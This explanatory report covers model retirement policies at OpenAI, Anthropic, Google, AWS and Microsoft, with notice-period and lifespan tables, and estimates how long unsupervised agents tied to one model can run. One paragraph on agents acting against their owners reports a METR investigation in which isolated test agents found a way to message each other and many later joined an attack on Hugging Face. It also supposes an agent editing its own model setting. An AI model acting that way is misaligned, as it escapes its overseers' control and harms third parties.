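# Hosted model retirement and the lifespan of unsupervised AI agents

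## What does an agent depend on when its model is hosted by someone else?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, acting on files, websites or other software. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it takes expensive specialised chips. Most agents have neither the weights nor the chips, so they send text over the internet to a company that holds the weights, runs the model on its own machines and sends text back. A model run this way is called a hosted model, and the company is called the provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, or a cloud platform like Amazon's or Microsoft's. Agents send requests through the provider API, and the provider charges for them.

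Well-known agents almost always run on a model hosted by someone else. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The index covers only public products, so it leaves out the small in-house agents that a company is perhaps most likely to lose track of.

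Providers withdraw old models on published dates, and an agent can lose its model while its own software still works. Does the withdrawal date limit how long an unsupervised agent can run, even if nobody shuts it down?

### One step of the loop

The scaffold (some developers say "harness") is the ordinary software around a model that turns it from something that only produces text into something that acts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold runs on the user's machine and assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to OpenAI in a web request, along with a credential in a header and the model ID, a text string that specifies which model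 to use.

The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments. Here the tool call is a shell command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. Codex then hands control back to the user. An agent with no user needs something else to start it again, such as a timer or an incoming message.

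Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same kind of loop, in which the model "never runs anything on its own." The model chooses the next action, and other software carries it out.

Codex's requests are stateless, meaning that OpenAI's server keeps no conversation between requests, so the scaffold sends the full history each time. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). Over 100 steps, the scaffold sends 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, about 5 million, although the final history is only 100,000 tokens long. At the price in OpenAI's *GPT-5* listing, $1.25 per million input tokens, that costs $6.31. The discounted rate for text the server has recently processed reduces this to about 74 cents if every repeated token qualifies. The model's output costs extra. Someone's account has to cover these small charges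 at every step.

### Which parts sit where

The agent's side consists of the scaffold, its settings, its tools, its memory (usually files or a database) and the stored credentials that let it into other systems. The provider's side consists of the weights, the computing power and the billing account. If the provider stops responding to requests, the agent's machine still holds its task list and passwords, but the agent has no model to decide what to do next.

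Anthropic requires a key in the header of every request, which ties the request to an account. So each step of the agent's loop needs a valid key, an account in good standing and the ID of a model that still works. A key or an account can fail at any time, for instance when a card expires or the provider revokes a user's access, but the provider announces a model's retirement to all its customers in advance.

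The provider sometimes hosts more than the model. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, so an agent that relies on them depends on Anthropic for those tools as well. An agent's memory can also depend partly on the provider. When a Codex conversation grows too long for the model to take in, OpenAI's server returns a shortened version for the scaffold to keep. Part of this version is encrypted, so the agent's machine can store it but can't read it. Bolin describes the encrypted part as preserving the model's understanding of the conversation so far.

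For some agents, the provider hosts the scaffold as well as the model. In May 2026 Google launched managed agents that run in sandboxes on its own computers, and OpenAI offers hosted sandboxes through its Agents API. The provider can then retire the scaffold along with the model. Google did so in September 2026, when it replaced its general-purpose Antigravity agent with a version whose built-in tools had different names and parameters. It scheduled the old version to shut down on 5 October. The rest of this discussion mostly concerns the more common arrangement, in which the owner runs the scaffold and rents only the model.

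### Pinned versions and aliases

Much depends on whether the model ID in the agent's request is a pinned version or an alias. A pinned version refers to one fixed version of a model. The provider can point an alias at a newer version without the user changing anything.

Pinned model IDs and aliases can be hard to tell apart by eye. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` as a pinned version, with the snapshot date at the end, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the most recent snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic dropped the dates in the next generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is pinned. This confuses developers often enough that Anthropic warns them about it. Pinning fixes only the weights and configuration. Anthropic can still change the software that serves the model, including its safety filters, and this sometimes changes the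 model's behaviour slightly.

Aliases also differ in whether they can move from one model to the next, and only those that can will protect an agent from retirement. Google's `gemini-flash-latest` follows each new release in the Flash line. Google pointed it at Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so an agent using that name changed models twice in four months without any change to its code. The alias `claude-sonnet-4-5` could only point to versions of Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, it was retired with the dated version on 30 November 2026. OpenAI likewise plans to shut down both `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December 2026.

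Changing the model ID usually means changing the program. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected code changes from the software-sharing site GitHub in which developers moved away from retired models. In 94% of them, the developers had to edit source code because they had written the model ID directly into it. The sample excludes applications that nobody updated, since they left no change to collect, but there is no obvious reason abandoned software would store its model ID more flexibly.

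### Active, legacy, deprecated, retired

Anthropic sorts its models into four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates and might be deprecated later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has announced that it will be retired, named a replacement and normally set a retirement date. Ordinary requests to a retired model fail. Deprecation and retirement matter most here, and the notice period between them ranges from about two weeks to a year.

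Other providers have similar stages under different names. The table lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's stages alongside those in Google's *Gemini deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle* (for Bedrock, Amazon's model platform) and Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform.

| Provider | Working as normal | Working, on the way out | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
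| OpenAI | Active | Deprecated | Shutdown |
| Google (Gemini API) | Stable, Preview | Deprecated | Shut down |
| Microsoft | Preview, Generally Available, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
| AWS | Active | Legacy | End-of-Life |

The label "legacy" is especially easy to misread because providers define it differently. At Anthropic, a legacy model has no retirement date yet, while at AWS it already has one. AWS also warns that existing customers may lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without using it, so an agent that runs once a month could lose its model well before its retirement date.

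Microsoft and Google also use "deprecated" inconsistently. In Microsoft's documentation, a deprecated model still works for existing customers. In the status field of Microsoft's API, "Deprecated" means the model is no longer available, and "Deprecating" marks the earlier stage. Google defines deprecation as an announcement that comes before shutdown, but when it deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash on 8 October 2026, it was already automatically routing requests for that model to a newer one.

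A model's retirement date also depends on the platform the agent uses to access it. Anthropic sets retirement dates for Claude models on the platforms it operates, and Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates for the same models. Google keeps separate retirement lists for Gemini models on Google Cloud and the Gemini API.

### Why providers retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models served. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users, saying this would preserve capacity for existing work and new applications. It did not deprecate those models. OpenAI is vaguer and mentions only the arrival of safer and more capable models.

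A company can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It went further with Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat site, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. But for a program using an API, someone has to request these exceptions, and an unsupervised agent has nobody to do that for it.

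### Three kinds of unsupervised agent

An unsupervised agent, as defined here, keeps running while no person reads its output, its error logs or the provider's notices. Even a simple script that summarises a mailbox every night would qualify once nobody read the summaries. Most working agents are supervised more closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, reports that 68% of agents ran at most 10 steps before a human stepped in. Staufer and colleagues use a scale of autonomy that describes the user's role, from operator to observer. An unsupervised agent falls outside that scale because it doesn't have even an observer.

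Agents probably end up unsupervised most often through neglect. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) covers an analysis by the security firm Arrakis of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. "Nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it," the firm's chief executive said. These figures somewhat overstate the number of forgotten agents, since some agents run only once a quarter. Dormant agents also make no requests that could fail. But outsiders could still start about a quarter of them through an unsecured web address, and 19% of all the agents studied used keys or tokens that never expire. A forgotten agent has only the settings its owner left, including the model ID.

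Other agents run alone by design. Their owners knew in advance that nobody would be watching and may have prepared for a model's retirement, for example by listing other models to try when the usual one fails. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 13% reported fully autonomous deployments (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). Only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, which helps explain why some agents are neglected.

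Some agents act against the wishes of their owner or developer. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 49.8% of respondents to a survey by the security vendor Salt Labs had confirmed or suspected an action by an agent that nobody intended, expected or authorised. That category is broad enough to include simple mistakes, such as deleting the wrong records, which are very different from an agent working to keep itself running. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated a more serious case. In OpenAI tests, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nothing in that account shows an agent trying to outlast its model. But an agent that strays so far from its task might also edit the setting that names its model,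 and what happens on the retirement date would then depend on that edit rather than on the owner's planning or neglect.

Suppose an agent's scaffold calls `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire that model on 22 January 2027, but nobody who looks after the agent has read the announcement. The agent's server stays on, its API key stays valid and its account stays funded. Does the agent stop on 22 January?

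## How much notice do providers promise, and how much do they give?

The agent in that example is billed to somebody's account, and Anthropic gave account holders 60 days' notice of Opus 4.5's retirement, the minimum under its policy. Other providers promise anything from six months' notice to no fixed period, and some have given less than they promised.

### The written policies

Most providers distinguish between generally available models, which they consider ready for live products, and previews, which they release early for testing. The table gives the policies for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini API and Google Cloud. Bedrock has two sets of rules. The newer rules come from AWS's current policy and the older ones from AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

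| Platform | Notice promised | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None stated |
| Microsoft Foundry | Retirement date 18 months after launch; email at least 60 days before it (30 for previews) | Emergency retirement for security or compliance; 12 months instead of 18 for some partners' models |
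| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for the rest | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |
| Amazon Bedrock, older models | At least 6 months, and at least 12 months on Bedrock in total | Price may rise after the first 3 months of notice |
| Gemini API | "Advance notice", with no number of days | Listed dates are the earliest possible ones |
| Google Cloud | No minimum; Google announces the date once the next stable version is out | New users lose access a month before retirement |

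OpenAI's "specialised variants" are versions of a model for a particular use, such as chat, coding in Codex or long research tasks. On Bedrock, each model's information page, called a model card, shows whether customers will get six months' or 45 days' notice.

Microsoft is unusual in publishing a generally available model's retirement date on the day the model launches. The date is set 18 months after launch, and Microsoft makes no separate retirement announcement. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months, names a replacement 90 to 120 days before retirement, and grants no extensions. A date fixed at launch is probably the most useful kind of notice for an agent that nobody will watch, because the owner can read it while still building the agent. An email sent 60 days before retirement may arrive long after the owner has forgotten the agent.

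Google also lists retirement dates for some Gemini models well ahead, but these are only the "earliest possible dates", and it promises to confirm the exact date later. In June 2026 it listed 16 October for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September it told existing users that it would keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice. An owner who treated 16 October as firm would have switched models too early, which does little harm. It is riskier to assume that a model with no listed date will stay, since Gemini 3.5 Flash had no shutdown date on the June list and Google replaced it four months later.

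OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to give less notice for safety, security or compliance reasons, and neither sets a minimum for those cases. Anthropic states no such exception, though it probably wouldn't keep serving a model for another 60 days after deciding the model was dangerous.

Providers can also change their notice policies. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page did not list image models among those that get three months' notice, so a developer could reasonably have expected six months for them. By November, OpenAI had added them to the three-month group. It gave three older image models 182 days' notice in June and gave `gpt-image-2` 92 days in November. OpenAI also removed a sentence promising "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance forces an early retirement.

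### Counting the days

The next table compares these promises with the notice providers actually gave, counted from the announcement to the retirement date. The last column shows the minimum notice under the current policy, which may not have applied to the oldest cases.

| Model | Platform | Announced | Retirement date | Days given | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 | 60 days |
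| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 8 October 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 182 | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku (São Paulo) | Amazon Bedrock | 13 October 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 31 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 6 months |
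| `computer-use-preview` | OpenAI | 22 April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 92 | About 2 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini API | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 | None |
| Veo 3.0 (video) | Gemini API | 15 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 15 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini API | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 | None |

Anthropic has given at least 60 days' notice every time, but it used to give more on average. Its first five retirement announcements, from September 2024 to October 2025, gave 63, 181, 189, 76 and 114 days, an average of about 125. The six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 all gave between 60 and 62, so the minimum is now the likely notice period for a Claude model. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 without setting a retirement date, so its notice period is unknown.

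Until October 2026, OpenAI mostly kept to its own minimums and sometimes gave far more notice. In April 2026 it announced a large batch of retirements, with 184 days' notice for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and other generally available models. Specialised variants and previews got 92 days, although OpenAI's policy required only about two weeks for previews. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread about that batch on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer still called the pace "super fast" and another predicted that `gpt-5.3-codex` would go next, at short notice. In October OpenAI did announce that model's retirement, but with 182 days' notice, about twice the minimum for a coding variant.

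Google's notice periods on the Gemini API vary the most. When it announced shutdown dates for preview models in 2026, it gave between 11 and 33 days' notice. The 11-day notice, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, caused less disruption because Google then redirected the old model ID to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview instead of letting requests fail.

Stable Gemini API models did not reliably get more notice than preview models. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 103 days, the Imagen 4 image models got 63, and the Veo 2 and Veo 3 video models got 15. Google rerouted requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash to a different model on the day it deprecated each one, so users got no notice of the change.

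Google Cloud gave Veo 3 customers more warning than the Gemini API did. In May, Google Cloud was already listing 30 June 2026 as the model's retirement date. On 1 June, the Gemini API's list still showed "Coming soon" instead of a date, and users there got the date two weeks later. The difference was far larger for `text-embedding-004`, a model that turns text into numbers for search. Google shut it down on the Gemini API in January 2026 after 42 days' notice, but set a retirement date of 1 April 2027 on Google Cloud.

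Notice for Claude models also differs by provider. Anthropic gave its own customers 61 days' notice of Sonnet 4.5's retirement, while AWS gave Bedrock customers 182 days and set an end date more than four months after Anthropic's.

AWS has not always given six months' notice either. In October 2026 it announced end dates for five older Claude models in regions including Mumbai, London, São Paulo and central Canada, giving customers 31 to 43 days' notice. It also moved the models straight into the period when prices may rise, which under its policy should start only after three months. AWS had retired one of the five, Claude 3 Haiku, in its main US and European regions a month earlier, after 184 days' notice, so customers elsewhere might have guessed that their regions would follow. AWS says a model's status can differ by region, but that doesn't explain why the notice fell so far short of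 the six-month minimum.

### The dispute over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

OpenAI departed most clearly from its policy on 14 October 2026, when it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Under the six-month rule they would have lasted until at least 14 April, so developers lost 90 days. Versions that developers had trained further on their own data will also shut down on 14 January.

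OpenAI has not publicly explained why it gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for website owners, compares the two periods and finds no reason in OpenAI's notice. OpenAI's *Changelog*, which records changes to its API, has no entry for 14 October.

On the public record, OpenAI broke its own rule, because none of the policy's exceptions obviously covers the decision. OpenAI didn't cite safety or compliance, and keeping the models in service for three more months would be odd if they had a serious safety problem. The policy allows three months' notice for specialised variants, and the two "mini" models could just about count as those. But OpenAI gave `gpt-5-mini` and `gpt-5-nano` 183 days' notice, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are the main models in their lines. In April, it had also given an older version of GPT-4o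 184 days' notice. OpenAI said the April retirements would improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. That reason could also apply here, but the policy doesn't allow shorter notice for it.

A small number of developers objected on the OpenAI Developer Forum. One described the shutdown as "without required notice" in a thread title, and by mid-November the thread had about 200 views and no replies. Another asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaved the same way, and received eight replies. By comparison, the thread on the April retirements had more than 8,000 views. Perhaps many developers had already moved on, or those still using the old models were not reading the forum. The threads don't show which, and people who had forgotten their agents would not have been there to complain.

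Digital Matters also raises practical objections. The last weeks of the notice period fall over Christmas and New Year, when fewer people are around to test a replacement. The shutdown notice lists only dated model IDs, such as `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, while most website plugins use the short form `gpt-4o-mini`. Digital Matters advises readers to assume that the short names will stop working too. The replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token than any of the four old models, but by default it reasons before answering, which can raise the bill and break older plugins.

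OpenAI had previously treated the API as the more stable way to reach these models. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, but said the API would not change for the time being. In its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI promised "advance notice" of any later retirement from the API. Ninety-two days' notice meets that vaguer promise but falls short of the six months in the API policy.

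Microsoft plans to let existing deployments of customised GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models run until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own.

### Who hears about it

Providers send notices to account holders. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model and adds the retirement to its deprecations page. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, but tells customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves, even on platforms that Anthropic operates. Microsoft emails the owner of the cloud subscription and posts a service-health alert that customers can have forwarded by text message. AWS promises to notify customers of the end date when the notice period begins. Google announces retirements in the Gemini API's release notes.

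The pages are public, so anyone can find most of these dates without an account. Some providers also publish dates in a form that software can check.

An email to the account holder may not reach the person who built the agent. The builder may have left the company, or the address may belong to a finance department that doesn't know the agent exists. An agent that runs once a quarter also might not count as active use when the provider decides whom to email, in which case nobody would be notified.

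An account holder who reads the email still has to work out which programs use the retiring models. OpenAI's April 2026 email, which a user copied into *Deprecation notice*, listed the models and their shutdown dates but not the programs that used them. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their usage by model and API key. This shows which agents need changing if each has its own key, but if several share one, somebody still has to search through their code.

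The notices sometimes contain mistakes. The April email listed an embedding model that OpenAI wasn't retiring and a GPT-4 preview that it had already shut down. The email also gave 23 July as the shutdown date for a text-to-speech model. That model then disappeared from the deprecations page and came back, and OpenAI now gives its shutdown date as 6 January 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI announced the retirement of `gpt-4o-audio`, among other models. A user pointed out in another forum thread, *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access*, that the real model IDs all had "preview" in them. An owner who searched for the exact name in the notice could have wrongly concluded that none of their agents would be affected.

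OpenAI's emails and its deprecations page have also been inconsistent. In one well-read thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum, a user complained that OpenAI had emailed customers about the January shutdown of its text-to-speech models without listing it on the page. The page now includes them, with a notice date of 1 October. In other threads, even people who were paying attention weren't sure which models would stop or when. They asked whether `gpt-5-mini` had the same end date on Microsoft's platform, and whether OpenAI was retiring only the dated version or the whole family.

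Many people use a model through another company or institution, and that organisation decides when to tell them. GitHub offers OpenAI's models in its Copilot coding assistant. Its *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users 25 days' notice in May 2026 that the model would leave Copilot, though OpenAI was still serving it to API customers months later. RWTH Aachen, a German university that gives staff and students access to several models, gave users 12 days' notice. Its IT Center's *Default Model Update and gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini Model Discontinuation (v1.14.0)* (2026) announced on 19 March that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would be withdrawn on 31 March, including for API key users. An agent running on such a key depends on the university's schedule as well as the provider's, and the provider's email about a retirement would go to the university.

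An agent normally runs as before until its model's retirement date. On Bedrock, however, the price of an older model can rise during the second half of its notice period, and the higher bill could prompt someone who reads it to look into a forgotten agent.

Longer notice helps most when an owner checks in occasionally. Suppose an owner looks at the provider's deprecations page once every 90 days, and announcements fall at random between visits. With 92 days' notice, the owner always visits at least once before the retirement. With 60 days' notice, the chance of a visit before the retirement is 60/90, or two in three, and with 11 days it is 11/90, or about one in eight. If the owner never looks, the chance is zero however long the notice is.

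## How long do models last, and how long would an agent tied to one have left?

If nobody reads a provider's notices, the time an agent has left depends on how long its model stays in service and how old the model was when the agent started. Recent models have lasted from 56 days to more than three years.

### Sixteen models, from release to withdrawal

The table gives the lifespans of 16 text models. Withdrawal means the day requests stop reaching the model, either because they fail or because automatic routing sends them to another model. Most of the release dates for OpenAI and Google models come from the companies' own changelogs. For Claude models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the table uses the date in the model ID, which can be a little earlier than the public launch.

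| Model | Provider | Released | Withdrawn | Days | Months | Requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | OpenAI | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 | 40.3 | Error |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 893 | 29.3 | Error |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 676 | 22.2 | Error |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 604 | 19.8 | Error |
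| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 | 17.5 | Rerouted |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 491 | 16.1 | Error |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 481 | 15.8 | Error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 14.0 | Error |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 365 | 12.0 | Error |
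| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 12.0 | Error |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI | 14 January 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 190 | 6.2 | Error |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 | 4.7 | Rerouted |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 137 | 4.5 | Error |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 | 3.6 | Rerouted |
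| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (due) | 63 | 2.1 | Rerouted |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 | 1.8 | Rerouted |

The three shortest-lived models in the table are all Gemini models that Google rerouted or will reroute. But Google shut down Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview after 83 days instead of rerouting it, and told users to switch to the stable version.

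These dates are for the Gemini API and for OpenAI's and Anthropic's own platforms. The same model can last much longer elsewhere. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page for Google Cloud gives a retirement date of 19 May 2027 "or later", at least 223 days after the Gemini API stopped offering it.

### Typical lifespans

The next table covers the text models that the three companies have withdrawn or plan to withdraw in 2026. It gives the median lifespan for each group and excludes previews, because providers offer those as temporary.

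| Group | Models | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | 17 | 604 days (20 months) | 431 days | 1,228 days |
| OpenAI, chat and Codex variants | 9 | 252 days (8 months) | 160 days | 303 days |
| Google, stable models on the Gemini API | 7 | 461 days (15 months) | 56 days | 532 days |
| Anthropic | 8 | 412 days (14 months) | 365 days | 774 days |

OpenAI's general models have the highest median lifespan, partly because six of the 17 were released in 2023 or the first half of 2024 and lasted more than 29 months. Without those six, the median is 555 days, or about 18 months. The OpenAI figures omit a few models whose release dates are missing from the changelog.

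OpenAI retires its specialised variants much sooner than its general models, which matters for agents because someone building a coding agent might well choose a Codex variant. It released GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026 and shut it down in July. It is giving GPT-5.3-Codex 401 days, so the next few variants may also last longer.

The chat variants are less stable than their lifespans suggest. OpenAI changed the model behind `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` in February 2026, two months after release, and the model behind `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` after 13 days.

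Google's median of 15 months is close to meaningless, because four of its seven models lasted between 15 and 18 months and the other three lasted less than five. Someone choosing a Gemini model in 2026 could not have relied on it.

Anthropic is the most predictable of the three. Six of its eight models lasted between 12 and 16 months. The other two, Opus 3 and Haiku 3, date from early 2024 and lasted about two years.

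The retirement dates that companies publish in advance also have a one-year minimum. Anthropic gives each active Claude model a "not sooner than" date one year after its launch. For example, it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and says it will retire the model no sooner than 9 November 2027. Google Cloud used to follow a similar rule, and according to the company, all four versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash lasted exactly 12 months there.

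Anthropic's dates are the earliest a model could be retired. Haiku 4.5's date was 15 October 2026, but the model was still active in early December, with no retirement announced.

### Are lifespans getting shorter?

All three providers will have withdrawn more models in 2026 than in either of the two previous years. The counts below cover only text models, and Google's exclude preview models. The 2026 figures include six OpenAI models and one Google model that are due to be withdrawn in December.

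| Provider | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 5 | 38 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Google (stable models) | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Of the 38 models behind OpenAI's jump in 2026, 18 were previews or specialised variants, many of them types that OpenAI hardly offered two years earlier. A company that releases more models will eventually withdraw more of them, even if each one lasts as long as before.

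Lifespans are hard to compare over time because a list of withdrawn models leaves out the ones still in service. A model released in 2026 can only be on such a list if it lasted less than a year, so recent models look shorter-lived than they are.

Google's record shows how large this bias can be. Google released ten stable Gemini text models in 2026, and seven were still in service in early December, so nobody can yet work out the typical lifespan of the ten. Of these, the table includes only the three that had been retired, which lasted 142, 63 and 56 days, compared with 532 days for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

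Grouping models by release year and checking how many are still running gives a fairer comparison, and it shows a clear fall in the lifespan of OpenAI's models. Its eight general text models from 2024 have a median lifespan of 29 months, counting announced shutdown dates that are still to come. The 14 such models its changelog lists for 2025 have a median of about 18 months. Only GPT-5.2 has no shutdown date yet, and the median will stay at about 18 months however long it lasts.

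Claude lifespans have fallen less. The six Claude models with 2024 dates in their IDs have a median lifespan of 16 months, and the seven from 2025 have a median of 13. Haiku 4.5 is the only one of the seven without a retirement date, and it is already old enough that its date can't change the median.

Among the 2025 models, though, Claude lifespans have mostly risen. Sonnet 3.7 lasted 12 months, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lasted 13, Opus 4.1 lasted 12, and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Opus 4.5 will have lasted nearly 15 when Anthropic retires it in January. Claude lifespans may have stopped falling at a little over a year, but six models are weak evidence for a trend.

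### How much time an agent has left

Few agents start on the day their model launches. The time an agent has left is:

**remaining life = the model's lifespan − the model's age when the agent started**

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 427 days, from 29 September 2025 to 30 November 2026. An agent that depended on it and started on launch day had all 427 days. An agent that started on 1 June 2026 had 182 days left, and one that started on 30 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the retirement, had 61.

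If start dates are spread evenly over the model's life, the remaining life falls steadily from 427 days to zero, so the average is half the lifespan:

**average remaining life = 427 ÷ 2 = 213.5 days, or about seven months**

Many agents would have much less time left than the average. A quarter would start in the last quarter of the model's life and have less than 107 days left. About one in seven would start after the model's retirement date had been announced.

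An even spread of start dates is probably too pessimistic, because developers tend to choose new models over old ones. Suppose instead that the number of new agents is highest on launch day and falls in a straight line to zero on the retirement date. The average agent would then have two-thirds of the model's lifespan left, or about 285 days. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 could be higher if most developers adopted it in the first few weeks. But some developers copy old code with the model ID still in it, and those agents have less time left.

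By the same arithmetic, an agent on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an average of 614 days left if start dates were spread evenly. An agent on Gemini 3.7 Flash had 28 days before another model began answering its requests.

The time left also depends on the platform. Amazon Bedrock will keep Sonnet 4.5 until 8 April 2027, so an agent that started there on 1 June 2026 would have 311 days instead of 182.

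The formula assumes that the agent's key and account keep working and that the agent uses only one model. A fallback list of other models could keep it running longer.

### When the provider has set no date

Providers have not announced an end date for most models in service, so the lifespan in the formula is unknown. An owner can still work out the minimum time the agent should have left. For a Claude model on Anthropic's own platforms, that minimum is the time until the "not sooner than" date or the 60 days' notice that Anthropic has to give, whichever is longer.

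An agent that starts on Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 December 2026 would have at least 62 days before the model is retired, because Anthropic says it won't retire it before 5 February 2027. Sixty days' notice given that day would end earlier, on 3 February, so it doesn't change the minimum. The table shows the same calculation for other models, using the end date where the provider has announced one.

| Model | Time left for an agent started on 5 December 2026 | Reason |
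|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 days | Shutdown on 11 December |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10 days, then another model answers | Rerouting on 15 December |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 days | Shutdown on 14 January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 days | Retirement on 22 January |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | At least 60 days | Notice period only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 62 days | "Not sooner than" date |
| GPT-5.1 | 117 days | Shutdown on 1 April |
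| GPT-5.5 | At least 6 months, if OpenAI keeps to its policy | Notice period only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | At least 339 days | "Not sooner than" date |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No minimum | Google promises no fixed notice |

These minimums can be far below the likely figure. GPT-5.5 was 225 days old on 5 December, and OpenAI's general models from 2025 have a median lifespan of about 555 days. If GPT-5.5 lasts that long, an agent that started on it that day would have about 330 days left.

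That estimate may be too high, since the lifespans of OpenAI's models have been getting shorter. GPT-5.4 nano, one of the few general models from 2026 that already have a shutdown date, will last only 380 days. If GPT-5.5 lasted that long, the agent would have 155 days left, which is less than the notice OpenAI promises. So either GPT-5.5 will last longer than GPT-5.4 nano, or OpenAI will break its notice policy, as it did with GPT-4.1.

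### Dates that move

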